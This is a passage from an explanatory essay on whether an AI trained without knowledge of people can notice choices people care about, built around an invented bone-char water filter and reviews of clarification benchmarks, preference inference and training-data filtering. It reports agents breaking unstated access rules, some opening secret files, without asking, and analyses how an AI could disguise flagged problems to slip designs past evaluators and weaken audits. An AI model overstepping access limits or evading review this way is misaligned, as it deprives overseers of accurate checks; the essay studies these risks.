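With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of tasks and kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs. When the constraints were left unstated, agents finished just as many tasks but broke the constraints nearly every time and hardly ever asked about them. An agent that hasn't been told its goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas one that hasn't been told the constraints can finish the job without meeting anything that prompts a question.

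One task is similar to the bone char case. Agents had to write a report from a website's access logs. Twelve runs used the same DeepSeek model, six with clear restrictions and six with vague ones, and none of the agents asked a question. In five runs the agent broke the rules on access, in some cases by opening secret material, but readers could not have told which runs these were because all twelve reports were identical to the last byte.

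The agents may not deserve all the blame for this. The clear version labelled the sensitive files as private or secret, while the vague version presented them as relevant to checking the report, so a careful person might have opened them too. The experiment shows that agents mostly obey stated restrictions, but not how often they would notice a file that looked sensitive if nobody had told them to avoid it.

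### Asking, assuming and failing to notice

An agent that doesn't ask may have noticed the gap and made an assumption, or it may not have noticed. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, separated these cases for deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent. The first versions mostly lacked limits on scope, precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers".

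Wen and colleagues sorted the responses of three agents into asking the user, stating an assumption and carrying on, or showing no sign of having noticed a gap. The last was the most common for every agent. When agents did notice a gap, they usually made an assumption instead of asking. Stating an assumption didn't reliably help, and in three of the four conditions those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious gaps, where guessing is riskier.

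The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could get a well-sourced answer to a question she hadn't meant to ask. Removing users' preferences usually lowered the scores less than removing the scope or the technical terms, and the drop was often not statistically significant. Preferences may matter less for research questions, but training a model on these scores would also reward it less for asking about preferences.

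An agent that notices missing information can still ask for it too late. Gulati and colleagues used 84 of Pu and colleagues' task variants and supplied the missing information at set points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a task. On short tool-use tasks, agents that started without a clear goal succeeded 78% of the time if they received it at the 10% point, 39% if they received it at the 70% point, and 40% if they never received it. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

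This pattern comes mainly from one set of tasks, and the figures for goals are based on 18 combinations of model and variant. On the office tasks, timing made no reliable difference to goals, and on the software tasks even a late answer helped. But the models clearly didn't ask early. In 300 sessions where they could ask at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the filter example, it is best to ask about bone char before anyone drinks the water.

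### What trained questioners learn to ask

Training can make models much better at asking questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a fairly small model to question people who report software faults before a separate agent tries to fix the faults. The agent fixed 36.8% of them with the small model's questions, which matched its result with GPT-5's questions. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per report, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

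Its reward measured two main things. The first was relevance, or whether a question asked for the kind of information that tends to help an agent fix a fault. To find out which kinds help, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the reports and compared how often the agent succeeded. Error messages appeared to help most, followed by details of how to make the repair. A description of what the user wanted the software to do appeared to help less, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the order.

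The second was whether users could answer the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used GPT-5 to check each question against the original, complete report, and counted it as answerable if that report contained the answer and the shortened version didn't. This sensibly discourages questions about a program's internal state that few users could answer, but it also discourages questions about anything missing from the original report. Suppose a repair would make the program log its users' home addresses. If the report never mentioned privacy, a question about whether users would mind would count as unanswerable, although any user could answer it.

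Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask about pictures that people want it to generate. They point out that what matters depends on the purpose. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. Their training begins with a detailed description of an image, which a language model splits into separate details with a weight for the importance of each. The software hides some of the details and gives the assistant the rest as a short request. The assistant's score is

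recovered utility = (total weight of hidden details recovered) / (total weight of all hidden details)

If the hidden details are a red car with a weight of 0.9 and a cat with a weight of 0.3, an assistant that discovers only the car scores 0.9/1.2, or 75%. With equal weights it would score 50%. In practice the weights hardly changed the results, and Pranav M R and colleagues report scores with equal weights.

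Seventy-six people then tested the trained assistant in 456 sessions. They produced images closer to a reference picture than they did with the untrained assistant, and needed fewer questions and less time. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated users how to question real ones. However, the reference picture defined a good result in advance, so nobody had to discover that they cared about something.

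Trinh and colleagues provide the best evidence that asking is a general skill. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model that earned 0.3 points for each question about a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward for the share of blockers it found. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself, not just to apply rules of thumb about databases.

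If they are right, part of the skill may not depend on knowledge of people, which would be encouraging for a science-only AI. But the two kinds of task are quite similar. Annotators put blockers in both by the same rules, and a model could do better on either just by learning to expect several gaps in every task. An AI with this skill would probably ask what "quick" means, but the instruction for the fluoride filter has no such gap, because the AI can build a working filter from either medium.

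### When the instructions are complete

These tests largely leave out value-laden choices because a test needs an agreed right answer. Trinh and colleagues therefore accepted only blockers with a single correct resolution. Some of their blockers do involve values. In one task, one instruction was to preserve the information in web links that shows where visitors came from, while another was to strip links clean. That plausibly sets marketing against privacy, but an agent could find the problem by noticing that the instructions conflict, and the benchmark recorded one correct answer.

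Pu and colleagues went further and removed variants that had become complete tasks in their own right. If someone shortens "find all users between 18 and 34" to "find all users", an agent can follow the new instruction exactly and has no gap to notice, even though the person who wrote the original wanted something else. Excluding these variants was reasonable in a test of missing information, but it removed the cases most like the filter, where the task is technically complete and people still care how the AI does it.

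The scoring can also count a good question as a mistake. Suppose Trinh and colleagues' benchmark included the filter, and its annotators had hidden only the household's size. An agent that asked whether anyone objected to animal bone would be told "irrelevant question", and its precision would fall. An agent in training would lose 0.1 points for asking. It would learn to ask about what annotators tend to hide. It would therefore get better at noticing bone char only if the annotators had thought of it.

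*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) includes choices that depend on people's values. It scored 25 language models on six behaviours that help people keep control of their own lives, including leaving important decisions to the user. In the tests of that behaviour, a simulated user asks the model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to leave a job, and says that they will act on the answer. Early versions were too easy because the models consistently declined to decide, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons for the model to take over, such as the user's stress. Across all six behaviours, they found low to moderate support for people's control, with large differences between developers.

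This measures whether a model leaves a choice to the user. It doesn't measure whether the model can detect an important choice, because the user has already said that there is one. A test of detection would leave that out. For example, a woman might ask for the cheapest care home for her father within 20 miles of her house. A search engine could answer her, but the model would have to notice by itself that her father may want a say in where he lives.

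A fair test would pair that request with one that has the same form but nothing comparable at stake, such as finding the cheapest storage unit for her furniture within 20 miles. A model that asks about the furniture's history as readily as about the father's wishes hasn't recognised which question matters. Among the benchmarks described here, the unstated constraints in *AM-Bench* come closest to such a test, because the agents could finish the work without noticing them. The agents did poorly on those constraints, but they were rules about files and tools, and models may be better at noticing that a person's wishes are at stake.

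*HumanAgencyBench* also tests whether a model respects a user's unusual values. A simulated user states a very unusual value, such as a preference for palindromes, and faces a choice between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. The model may respect that value or steer the user towards the benefit. Anthropic's models supported human control the most overall but did worst on this behaviour, which suggests a possible weakness in what models learn from human writing. If a model can push back against an unusual value the user has just stated, it may be even less likely to ask about one that nobody has mentioned. Such a model would serve the families in the upper village less well than it would serve people with more common concerns.

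### An experiment on a model that has not learned about people

All the models in these tests learned from ordinary human writing, including many examples of people asking, objecting and explaining what they meant, before anyone trained them to ask questions or tested them on it. Several then practised on simulated users, which were also language models trained on human writing. A model that asks a good question may be relying on a technical sign that a science-only AI could also use, or on what it has learned about people. The results don't show which, so they aren't evidence that a science-only AI could do as well.

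Researchers could separate them by giving the same test to models with different training. One model would learn from ordinary text, and another only from science, engineering and mathematics, with material about people taken out. The second would have less to learn from, so it might do worse just because it is less capable. A third model should therefore learn from a smaller amount of ordinary text, chosen so that its technical skill matches the second model's.

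Each model would rank the choices in the same set of engineering designs by how much they seemed to need a person's decision. Software would turn the highest-ranked choices into questions, so that clumsy wording wouldn't lower a model's score. People from the communities that would use the designs would then say which choices they cared about. A language model couldn't stand in for them, because the scores would then measure agreement with its predictions of what people want. The people's answers would also have to stay out of the training data.

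In the invented example used earlier, a village cares about 40 of 1,000 choices, and a detector that flags 100 at random catches four. Suppose the matched model trained on ordinary text catches 30. If the science-only model catches about four, its technical knowledge doesn't help it find what people care about. If it catches 25, technical signs are enough to find most of what the matched model finds, and the case for keeping such a system ignorant of people becomes much stronger. Which choices it catches also matters. A model that found every contaminated well but missed every objection like the one to bone char might score fairly well and still fail the upper village.

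None of the studies described here ran this experiment. The hardest part would probably be making the training data, because technical writing contains a good deal about people. Brunson and Sabatini, for example, remark in an engineering paper on fluoride removal that some bones may offend religious beliefs. A model trained on that paper might ask about bone char, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that it had recognised the issue from technical facts.

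An easier experiment would change the descriptions instead of the training. Researchers could ask an ordinary language model to choose between bone char and activated alumina, then repeat the test with bone char described only as a porous form of calcium phosphate. If the model raised a question only in the first case, that question would have depended on knowing that the material was bone. This wouldn't prove that a science-only AI must fail, because such an AI might pick up on something else. But it might fail even when the description included the word "bone", if it had learned only the chemistry of bone.

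## Does asking questions teach the system what people value?

If a science-only AI asks the upper village whether its water may pass through cow bone, the reply will give the AI information about people, which its builder wanted to keep out. If the AI learns from every reply, it may end up with the model of people she was trying to avoid. If it learns nothing from the replies, the village has to answer the same question again in every new project.

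Preferences can also enter the system before anyone answers a question. The task and the training text contain some, and a builder adds more by training a detector on examples of what people cared about.

### What the task and the surroundings give away

Kumar and Garrabrant describe "implicit human models" in *Thoughts on Human Models*. A transit system is for people to use, so it is hard even to specify the design task without modelling people. An abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, particularly if it encodes a problem people have. The instruction for the fluoride filter is short, but it shows that somebody wants less fluoride in this water, that 1.5 mg/L is low enough for them, and that they live in households. An AI couldn't learn any of this from chemistry, but none of it suggests that anyone might object to bone.

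The AI could learn much more if it saw the place it was working in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that infers preferences from the state of a room. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does and goes around it.

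The robot compares possible preferences by how likely each one makes the state it finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state of the room when the robot arrives, and θ is a set of weights for the things Alice might care about, such as broken vases or carpets. The sum runs over every sequence of past events τ that could have ended in s₀. The method assumes that Alice usually, but not always, does what best serves her preferences. It looks for the weights that best explain s₀, allowing for prior beliefs about them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vase had a 10% chance of surviving if Alice didn't care about it and a 99% chance if she did. Starting from even odds, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.10), or about 91%.

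Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability in small gridworlds. Both methods kept the robot from breaking the vase or stepping on a toy train. Their method also led the robot to pick apples, because Alice had left two in a basket. It led the robot to put a fresh battery in the train, because one battery was gone and the train was running. Relative reachability counted using up a battery as damage, and it gave the robot no reason to pick apples.

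The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she had avoided it, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, so it left the vase intact. The same could apply to bone char. If nobody has ever offered the upper village a bone char filter, the lack of bone char filters there doesn't show that people object to them. But if families walk past a free heap of cow bones to buy alumina from the city, an AI could infer that something about the bones puts them off.

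These experiments relied on strong assumptions. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and people had written the list of features it considered, including the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned components to extend the method to simulated robots, and reproduced a specific skill from a single snapshot of an expert at work. Shah and colleagues also note that the method would miss some preferences. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so its presence isn't evidence of what they have been trying to achieve. The same is largely true of clean groundwater.

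A builder who wants an ignorant AI therefore has to be careful with engineering data as well as photographs of the village. A catalogue of existing filters partly records what buyers accepted, and a price list reflects what they were willing to pay for.

### What filtering the training text removes

The builder could try to remove text about people from the training data. Recent experiments have removed much narrower subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared dropping whole documents with filtering individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about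 1/7,000 of the computing power. Dropping documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects.

Token filtering seems well suited to text about bone char, because it could remove Brunson and Sabatini's remark about religious beliefs and keep the chemistry around it. Missing even a few such remarks may matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

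In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that excluded text related to biological threats. The models stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, but they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A science-only AI might likewise know nothing about religious rules on food and still make full use of a villager's reply, as long as the reply stayed in its context.

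O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. What people care about seems to include some of each. Few documents about water mention that some families refuse cow bone, so a filter could plausibly remove that fact. But much engineering, from safety margins to delivery times, implies that people don't want to be poisoned or kept waiting, and the builder can't remove this without removing much of the engineering. She would also need to build software that recognises text about what people care about, which is a lot like building the detector.

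Models can also recover part of a missing skill from the rest of their data. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games in which no king was ever attacked, or "in check". At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move that was played above every other legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models that had seen checks. So the models had learned from games without checks how to choose a good reply to one. They were much worse at following the rule that a player must deal with a check. In a related test, a model that had never been trained on replies to checks put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored them, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

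Once Marosi and Antal put the missing data back, chess models learned the rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% if one counts the warm-up training that came first. A scrambled version of the rule, equally hard for a new model to learn, took them 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. (This doesn't contradict the persistent ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues found, because 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what their models had originally trained on.)

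It is unclear whether preferences work like chess rules. If they do, a science-only AI might need only a few answers to learn that people mind contaminated wells, because it already knows from toxicology what contaminated water does to a body. It would probably be slower to learn that some people object to bone char, because an objection to cow bone looks as arbitrary as the scrambled rule if chemistry is all you have to judge it by.

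### Labels for what people cared about

Suppose the builder collects past designs, has villagers label each choice "we cared" or "we didn't", and trains a detector to predict the labels. Even if its inputs are purely technical, the detector is a human model because it predicts what people care about. It is a narrow one, though, since the labels don't record which option anyone wanted. If villagers labelled the choice of medium "we cared", the detector would have no information about whether they refuse bone char or insist on it.

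The labels also carry little information. If people cared about 40 of 1,000 choices, each label carries on average

−0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits,

so all 1,000 carry about 240 bits. That is as much as a computer uses to store 30 letters of ordinary text. A builder who only uses the villagers' complaints to tune a threshold passes on even less, since a choice among 1,000 settings carries at most 10 bits.

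What a detector learns from those bits depends on what it already knows. Suppose the labels show that people cared about bone char, a leather washer and glue made from hooves. A detector with only basic chemistry might learn to flag calcium phosphate and certain proteins. One that also knew biology might identify all three materials as animal products. A very capable one might infer that some people have rules about animals, and then correctly flag a material that appeared in none of the labelled designs. When the builder selects for accuracy on new cases, she therefore also selects for a fuller model of humans. Rewarding an AI for good questions has the same effect, because somebody has to judge which questions were good.

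### What one answer can teach

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the AI already thinks one answer is more likely. If the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that the village objects to bone char, the answer carries an average of 0.72 bits. An explanation, such as "not cows, but goats would be fine", can carry far more. A builder who wants to limit what the AI learns could therefore restrict people to yes or no, though she would lose remarks that might have improved the design.

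One bit can still tell the AI about many materials if people's views on them are connected. Suppose the AI has to learn which of ten materials the village accepts. If the village's views on them are independent, as Zhang and colleagues assumed for their robot, one answer settles only one material. But if the village accepts either all ten or none, there is only one bit to learn, and one answer settles them all. The AI has to know beforehand that the views are connected, though, and the answer doesn't contain that knowledge about people.

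### Bone char over ten projects

Suppose the upper village commissions ten projects over several years, and each contains one choice that the detector flags:

- Projects 1 to 4 are water filters that could use bone char.
- Projects 5 to 7 would put other animal material in contact with drinking water: hoof glue in a tank, a leather washer in a pump and animal fat on a valve.
- Projects 8 and 9 use animal material elsewhere, as bone meal on a field and a leather belt in a mill.
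- Project 10 is a well, which could go beside the graveyard or in an open field.

The families who refuse bone char don't want any animal material touching their water, and they don't want to drink water drawn from beside a graveyard. They don't object to the bone meal or the belt.

**Constructed example: what the AI can do with the village's answers over ten projects.**

| What the AI does with an answer | Questions asked | Wrong decisions made without asking | What it keeps |
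|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets it after the project | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| Reuses it only for the same choice | 7 | 0 | Seven separate answers |
| Extends it to all animal material that touches drinking water | 4 | 0 | A rule and three other answers |
| Extends it to all animal material | 2 | 2 (it rules out the bone meal and the belt) | A rule that is too broad and one other answer |
| Works out why the families object and predicts the rest | 1 | 0 | A model of the families' beliefs |

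The first "no" fits all of these generalisations, as well as "nothing porous" and "nothing made of calcium phosphate", so the AI can't tell which is right. If eight rules were equally plausible, it would need at least three yes-or-no answers to pick one. To pick one from a single answer, it would already have to know what sort of rule people tend to have.

An AI might also generalise too little. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and gave it 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal reply was to block. An AI that learned this narrowly from the village's answers would still have to ask about hoof glue, though asking would at least be safe.

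The AI in the last row asks only one question and gets everything right. But it has made nine decisions for the village, when it was only supposed to detect the village's choices. If the families changed their minds, or a new family with different beliefs moved in, it wouldn't find out. The forgetful AI is tedious, but it lets the village decide every time. Even reusing an answer for the same choice requires a small human model, because the AI has to predict that the village still feels the same way.

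Generalising is riskier when the ten projects are in ten different villages. Suppose one village in five objects to bone char, and the AI stops asking if the first three villages accept it. All three will accept about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and the AI will then build bone char filters for the other seven villages, of which 1.4 on average will object.

The builder could keep the answers in a written record outside the AI and supply only the entries a project needs. The open-book results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an otherwise ignorant model could use such a record. They propose a similar arrangement for hazardous biology, in which a provider gives a model access to a database only when the model is working with trusted users. A written record is also easy to delete, while Rathi and Radford point out that what a model has learned in training is hard to remove.

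### Is human modelling a matter of degree?

In 2021, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah debated how much an AI learns about people from the way they train it. Shah suggested a 0-to-10 scale for how much a system models people, because treating it as all or nothing leads to too many false statements. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and less on the source of its feedback. People could train a highly capable physics system that knew little about them. By that reasoning, an AI that designs filters would stay near the bottom of the scale even if villagers answered its questions.

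Garrabrant replied that in the training methods they were discussing, people also oversee how the AI works, and this oversight brings in rich human judgement even when the task doesn't. Shah agreed, and said he had started with a stronger claim because he hadn't appreciated this point. His revised claim was that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on the process behind them will contain a lot of information about people unless there happens to be a standard of good reasoning that doesn't depend on them. He guessed that feedback on process would multiply the information about people by ten for a physics task, a figure he said he had made up, and add about 1% for sales or marketing.

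Those two guesses may describe similar amounts of added information. Suppose a physics task by itself gives an AI 100 units of information about people, and a marketing task gives it 100,000. Multiplying the first amount by ten adds 900 units, and increasing the second by 1% adds 1,000. So overseers could be teaching both systems about the same amount, and the teaching would stand out in the physics system only because that system had so little information about people to begin with.

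For the filter AI, a fluoride reading from an electrode is feedback on results, and it contains no information about the villagers beyond the target they set. "You should have asked us about the bone" is feedback on process. A builder who trains a detector with remarks like this is using process feedback, which Shah came to think contains far more human information. The answer "no bone char" seems to fall in between, because the AI learns from it what this design has to satisfy but not how to recognise the next choice that matters.

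Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed about what researchers should do. Garrabrant wanted more work on AI without human models because its risks differ in kind from those of AI that learns from human oversight, and he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan. Shah thought learning from human oversight was far more likely to succeed. He expected ignorance of people to offer some protection while systems were only somewhat smarter than humans, but not indefinitely. A much more capable system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about people, and might learn very quickly. The chess results make such fast learning more plausible, although those models learned only because the experimenters gave them the missing data.

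### Which knowledge does the damage?

Even if human modelling is a matter of degree, some kinds of knowledge about people are more dangerous than others. A builder could give the AI a fixed list of protected features, such as "animal material in contact with drinking water". She could also train a classifier on the villagers' labels to recognise what concerns them, or use a model that predicts what people will say or do in response to any design or question.

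**Constructed comparison: how each kind of knowledge bears on the reasons for leaving human models out.**

| Reason | Fixed list | Classifier of concern | Predictor of reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Little effect, since auditors can read the list | Weaker audits if the AI can adjust a design until nothing raises a flag | Much weaker audits, since the AI can search for designs that evaluators will like |
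| Manipulation | Little use | Shows which choices to hide | Shows how to word a question to get a yes |
| A flipped sign | The AI prefers materials on the list | The AI asks about housings and keeps quiet about leaching | The AI picks whatever people would hate most |
| Threats from others | A target only if the AI tries to protect what is listed | No obvious target while the AI only asks questions | A serious target if the AI tries to please people |
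| Models that could suffer or have goals | No | Very unlikely | Possible if it simulates people in detail |

The fixed list does well on every row. For instance, if the sign were flipped, the AI would choose bone char on purpose. That would be bad for the families who object, but it couldn't harm anything the list leaves out. The predictor does badly on every row, and the classifier of concern is the difficult case.

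One view is that a human model this small is harmless. The labels behind it carry no more information than a few words of text, and they don't reveal what anyone prefers or what would persuade them. The audit argument seems compatible with this view. Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to model humans very well or not at all, but they state the problem in terms of mutual information between the AI's outputs and its auditors' judgement. Mutual information is a matter of degree, so a small human model should weaken an audit only slightly.

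The opposing view is that any such model weakens the audit, and that even a little information can do a lot of damage when an AI searches for ways to use it. Suppose 100 of 200 designs contain a serious problem, the classifier flags 75 of the 100, and evaluators approve every design without a flag. They approve 125 designs, of which 25, or 20%, have a problem. Now suppose the AI learns to disguise 60 of the 75 flagged problems, for example by describing bone char as porous calcium phosphate. The evaluators then approve 185 designs, of which 85, or 46%, have a problem. The AI can do this without understanding why anyone objects to bone, as long as it knows which descriptions raise a flag and has a reason to avoid flags, such as a reward for asking fewer questions.

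By 2021, Garrabrant had another reason for concern, which he considered stronger than those in the original post. He expected it to be much easier to check that an AI isn't thinking about people at all than to check that it thinks about them only in acceptable ways. If so, even a harmless classifier would make the AI harder to audit, because some traces of human modelling would be expected and auditors could no longer treat finding them as a warning sign. No one could yet carry out such a check reliably, and Garrabrant thought that learning to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans might take 20 years of work.

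This concern seems strong when the classifier is part of the AI that designs the filter, but weak when it is a separate program that examines finished designs. If it is separate, the classifier contains a model of people but the designer doesn't, so auditors can still treat any trace of people inside the designer as a warning. The separation also makes it harder for the designer to learn what gets flagged, though the builder could still weaken the audit by reworking the designer until its designs passed.

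However, when the upper village refuses bone char, the designer has to find out so that it can switch to alumina. Over ten projects, it could learn a good deal from such corrections. The builder can prevent this by starting each project with a fresh copy of the designer. But a fresh copy won't know about the refusal, so unless somebody gives it the record, its next filter may well use bone char again.

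## What must people supply, and how many questions would they face?

If the AI that designs the filter starts each project afresh, people have to supply some knowledge of what they care about every time. They could write a list before the AI starts, search through its choices afterwards, or have a separate reviewer who knows people read the choices for them. All three keep this knowledge outside the AI, but they miss different choices and take different amounts of people's time.

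### A list written in advance

The builder and the villagers could agree on a list of protected features, such as "animal material in contact with drinking water" or "fluoride reaching a neighbour's well". The AI would then ask about any design that affected one of them. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm could remove questions whose answers wouldn't change the design. All the knowledge of values is in the list, which the village can amend, so the AI only has to compare each design's materials and predicted effects with the entries.

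As the example of the well beside the graveyard showed, a list covers only what its writers foresaw. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on how to make AI systems act in line with human values. They trace one of the main risks these papers discuss to people's inability to anticipate every situation an AI may encounter. They also note that hundreds of guidelines for AI exist but too often describe values in vague terms. Developers then have to interpret the terms themselves, and may do so inconsistently.

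More precise entries are clearer but cover less. An entry that names bone char covers only that material. "Respect local beliefs" would cover both bone char and the graveyard, but a science-only AI couldn't apply it because it doesn't know what anyone believes.

The villagers know their own objections better than the builder does, so it helps if they write the list. But a family that has never heard of bone char has no reason to mention bones when asked what it wants from a water filter.

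### A log of every choice

The AI could instead record every choice it makes, with the options and its reasons, and leave people to search the record. The readers then supply the knowledge of values, and they only have to recognise a problem when they see it. They can also return to the record later. If doctors discovered in ten years that some metal was harmful, the village could look up which of its filters contained it.

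Reading 10,000 entries at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. Most people would search for particular words instead, and they would find only what they thought to look for. A villager who searched for "bone" would find nothing if the AI had recorded the medium as porous calcium phosphate.

A log also contains only the choices the AI recognised as choices. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, divide choosing into four stages: noticing that there is a choice, listing the options, picking one and checking it. An analyst who makes an assumption without realising it skips the first stage. Similarly, if the AI's leaching software ignores the metal that makes water bitter, the log will have no entry about taste.

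Some choices come before the AI starts work or after it has finished. The *Gedetailleerde leidraad*, detailed guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that analysts make value-laden choices when they frame a problem, select data and models, and word their conclusions. An engineering log would mostly cover the choices of data and models. It probably wouldn't include the option of building one shared treatment plant for the village, because the instruction already specified a household filter.

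### Searching a model for assumptions

Kloprogge and colleagues developed a procedure for finding assumptions that analysts may not have noticed making. They tried it on a forecast in the fifth Dutch Environmental Outlook, published in 2000. The forecast gave the number of people in the Netherlands who would die early or need emergency hospital treatment because of ozone, in years up to 2030. Analysts had estimated future emissions from economic scenarios, calculated ozone levels from those emissions with a smog model, and used two health studies to estimate the resulting deaths and hospital admissions.

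The procedure has seven steps:

1. Analysts list the assumptions behind the result, including unstated ones. For ozone, interviews and documents produced 18, and experts at a workshop added six more.
2. Participants rank the assumptions by importance. Each expert picked seven, and 14 of the 24 assumptions received at least one vote.
3. They score each important assumption from 0 to 2 on six criteria. These are how little a shortage of time, money or data influenced the choice, how plausible the assumption is, how few alternatives there were, whether other experts would have made it, whether stakeholders would have made it, and how little it depends on the analyst's own views and interests. A low score means more room for value judgements.
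4. They also score its influence on the result, where 0 is the strongest. An assumption with low scores on both counts is a "weak link".
5. They look at the separate criteria to see what kind of value judgement may have played a part and where they disagree.
6. Analysts rerun the calculation with different assumptions, or replace the weak ones.
7. They tell readers about the important assumptions and how much these affect the result, much as a leaflet accompanies a medicine.

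The Outlook was already in print, so the workshop tested only the earlier steps.

**Five of the assumptions in the ozone forecast, with average scores from Kloprogge and colleagues.**

| Assumption | Source | Six criteria | Influence | Weak link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the step from ozone to deaths, only the estimated health risk is uncertain | Workshop | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The global background level of ozone stays constant | Workshop | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
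| The worst weather for ozone today will also be the worst in future | Documents | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Emission rates and economic growth develop in step across Europe | Workshop | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Emissions abroad are the same in both economic scenarios | Documents | 0.5 | 1.1 | No |

Three of the four weak links were among the six assumptions that the workshop added. In a second case, about the length of the growing season, only one of the four weak links came from the workshop. The results still suggest that people who read a model together can find important assumptions that interviews and documents don't reveal.

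A weak link isn't necessarily a choice that people would care about. Kloprogge and colleagues use "value-laden" more broadly than this reference does, including for choices that reflect an analyst's training, preferred methods or lack of time. For example, the experts considered a constant background level of ozone implausible and saw many alternatives, but thought the assumption hardly depended on the analyst's views or interests. People may still care about the assumption because it affects how many deaths the government expects.

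A science-only AI could do parts of this procedure well. Ideally, analysts would measure each assumption's influence by changing it and recalculating the result. According to PBL's *Goals and use*, a guide to the method, this is often not feasible because it requires new models. An AI could presumably build and run those models much more easily.

But ranking choices by their influence on the result would again eliminate bone char, this time at step 2. The ozone group avoided this by accident. Its facilitator told the experts they could also pick assumptions for their relevance to policy, so they ranked the one about emissions abroad second despite its modest influence. With the same instruction, a villager at the workshop could have ranked bone char first.

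Experts can't easily stand in for the villager. Several participants found it hard to judge whether stakeholders would have made the same assumption. Some had no idea what score to give, and others thought it depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Some suggested inviting stakeholders to take part. PBL also warns that the results can depend on who attends and how the facilitator runs the session, and that the method offers no clear way to handle strong disagreement about the scores.

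The workshop took four hours, and the ozone group ran out of time after discussing seven of its 14 important assumptions. The Outlook contained hundreds of such indicators. If 300 of them each took five people four hours, the total would be 6,000 hours of expert time.

### A separate reviewer

A reviewer who knows people could read the science-only AI's choices and mark the ones people might care about. The reviewer could be an engineer from the region or a language model trained on ordinary text. Either might recognise an objection that nobody had listed, such as the one to the graveyard well.

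A machine reviewer would be a human model, like the separate classifier described earlier, so the builder has to keep the reviewer's comments out of the designer's training.

A reviewer that reads only the designer's summary may pass over bone char, but a supplier's catalogue or a description of the manufacturing process would probably show where the material came from. The builder should therefore give the reviewer the original records as well as the summary. A reviewer may also overlook uncommon concerns. For example, an engineer from the lower village might not think to mention bone char.

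A language model can read 10,000 entries, a task that would bore a person. In the tests described earlier, such models rarely asked about unstated constraints, but they also had a task to finish. A model whose only job is to review choices might detect more of them, but those tests didn't measure this.

### The arithmetic of questions

Whichever arrangement the builder uses, somebody has to answer the questions it produces. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a large project involves 10,000 choices, of which 100 are value-laden. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces

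0.90 × 100 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 90 + 495 = 585 questions.

At five minutes each, they take about 49 hours to answer. Only 90 of them, or 15%, are about something people care about.

**Illustration: how the burden changes with the false-flag rate, if the detector still catches 90 of the 100 value-laden choices.**

| Share of other choices wrongly flagged | Needless questions | All questions | Share needed | Time to answer |
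|---|---|---|---|---|
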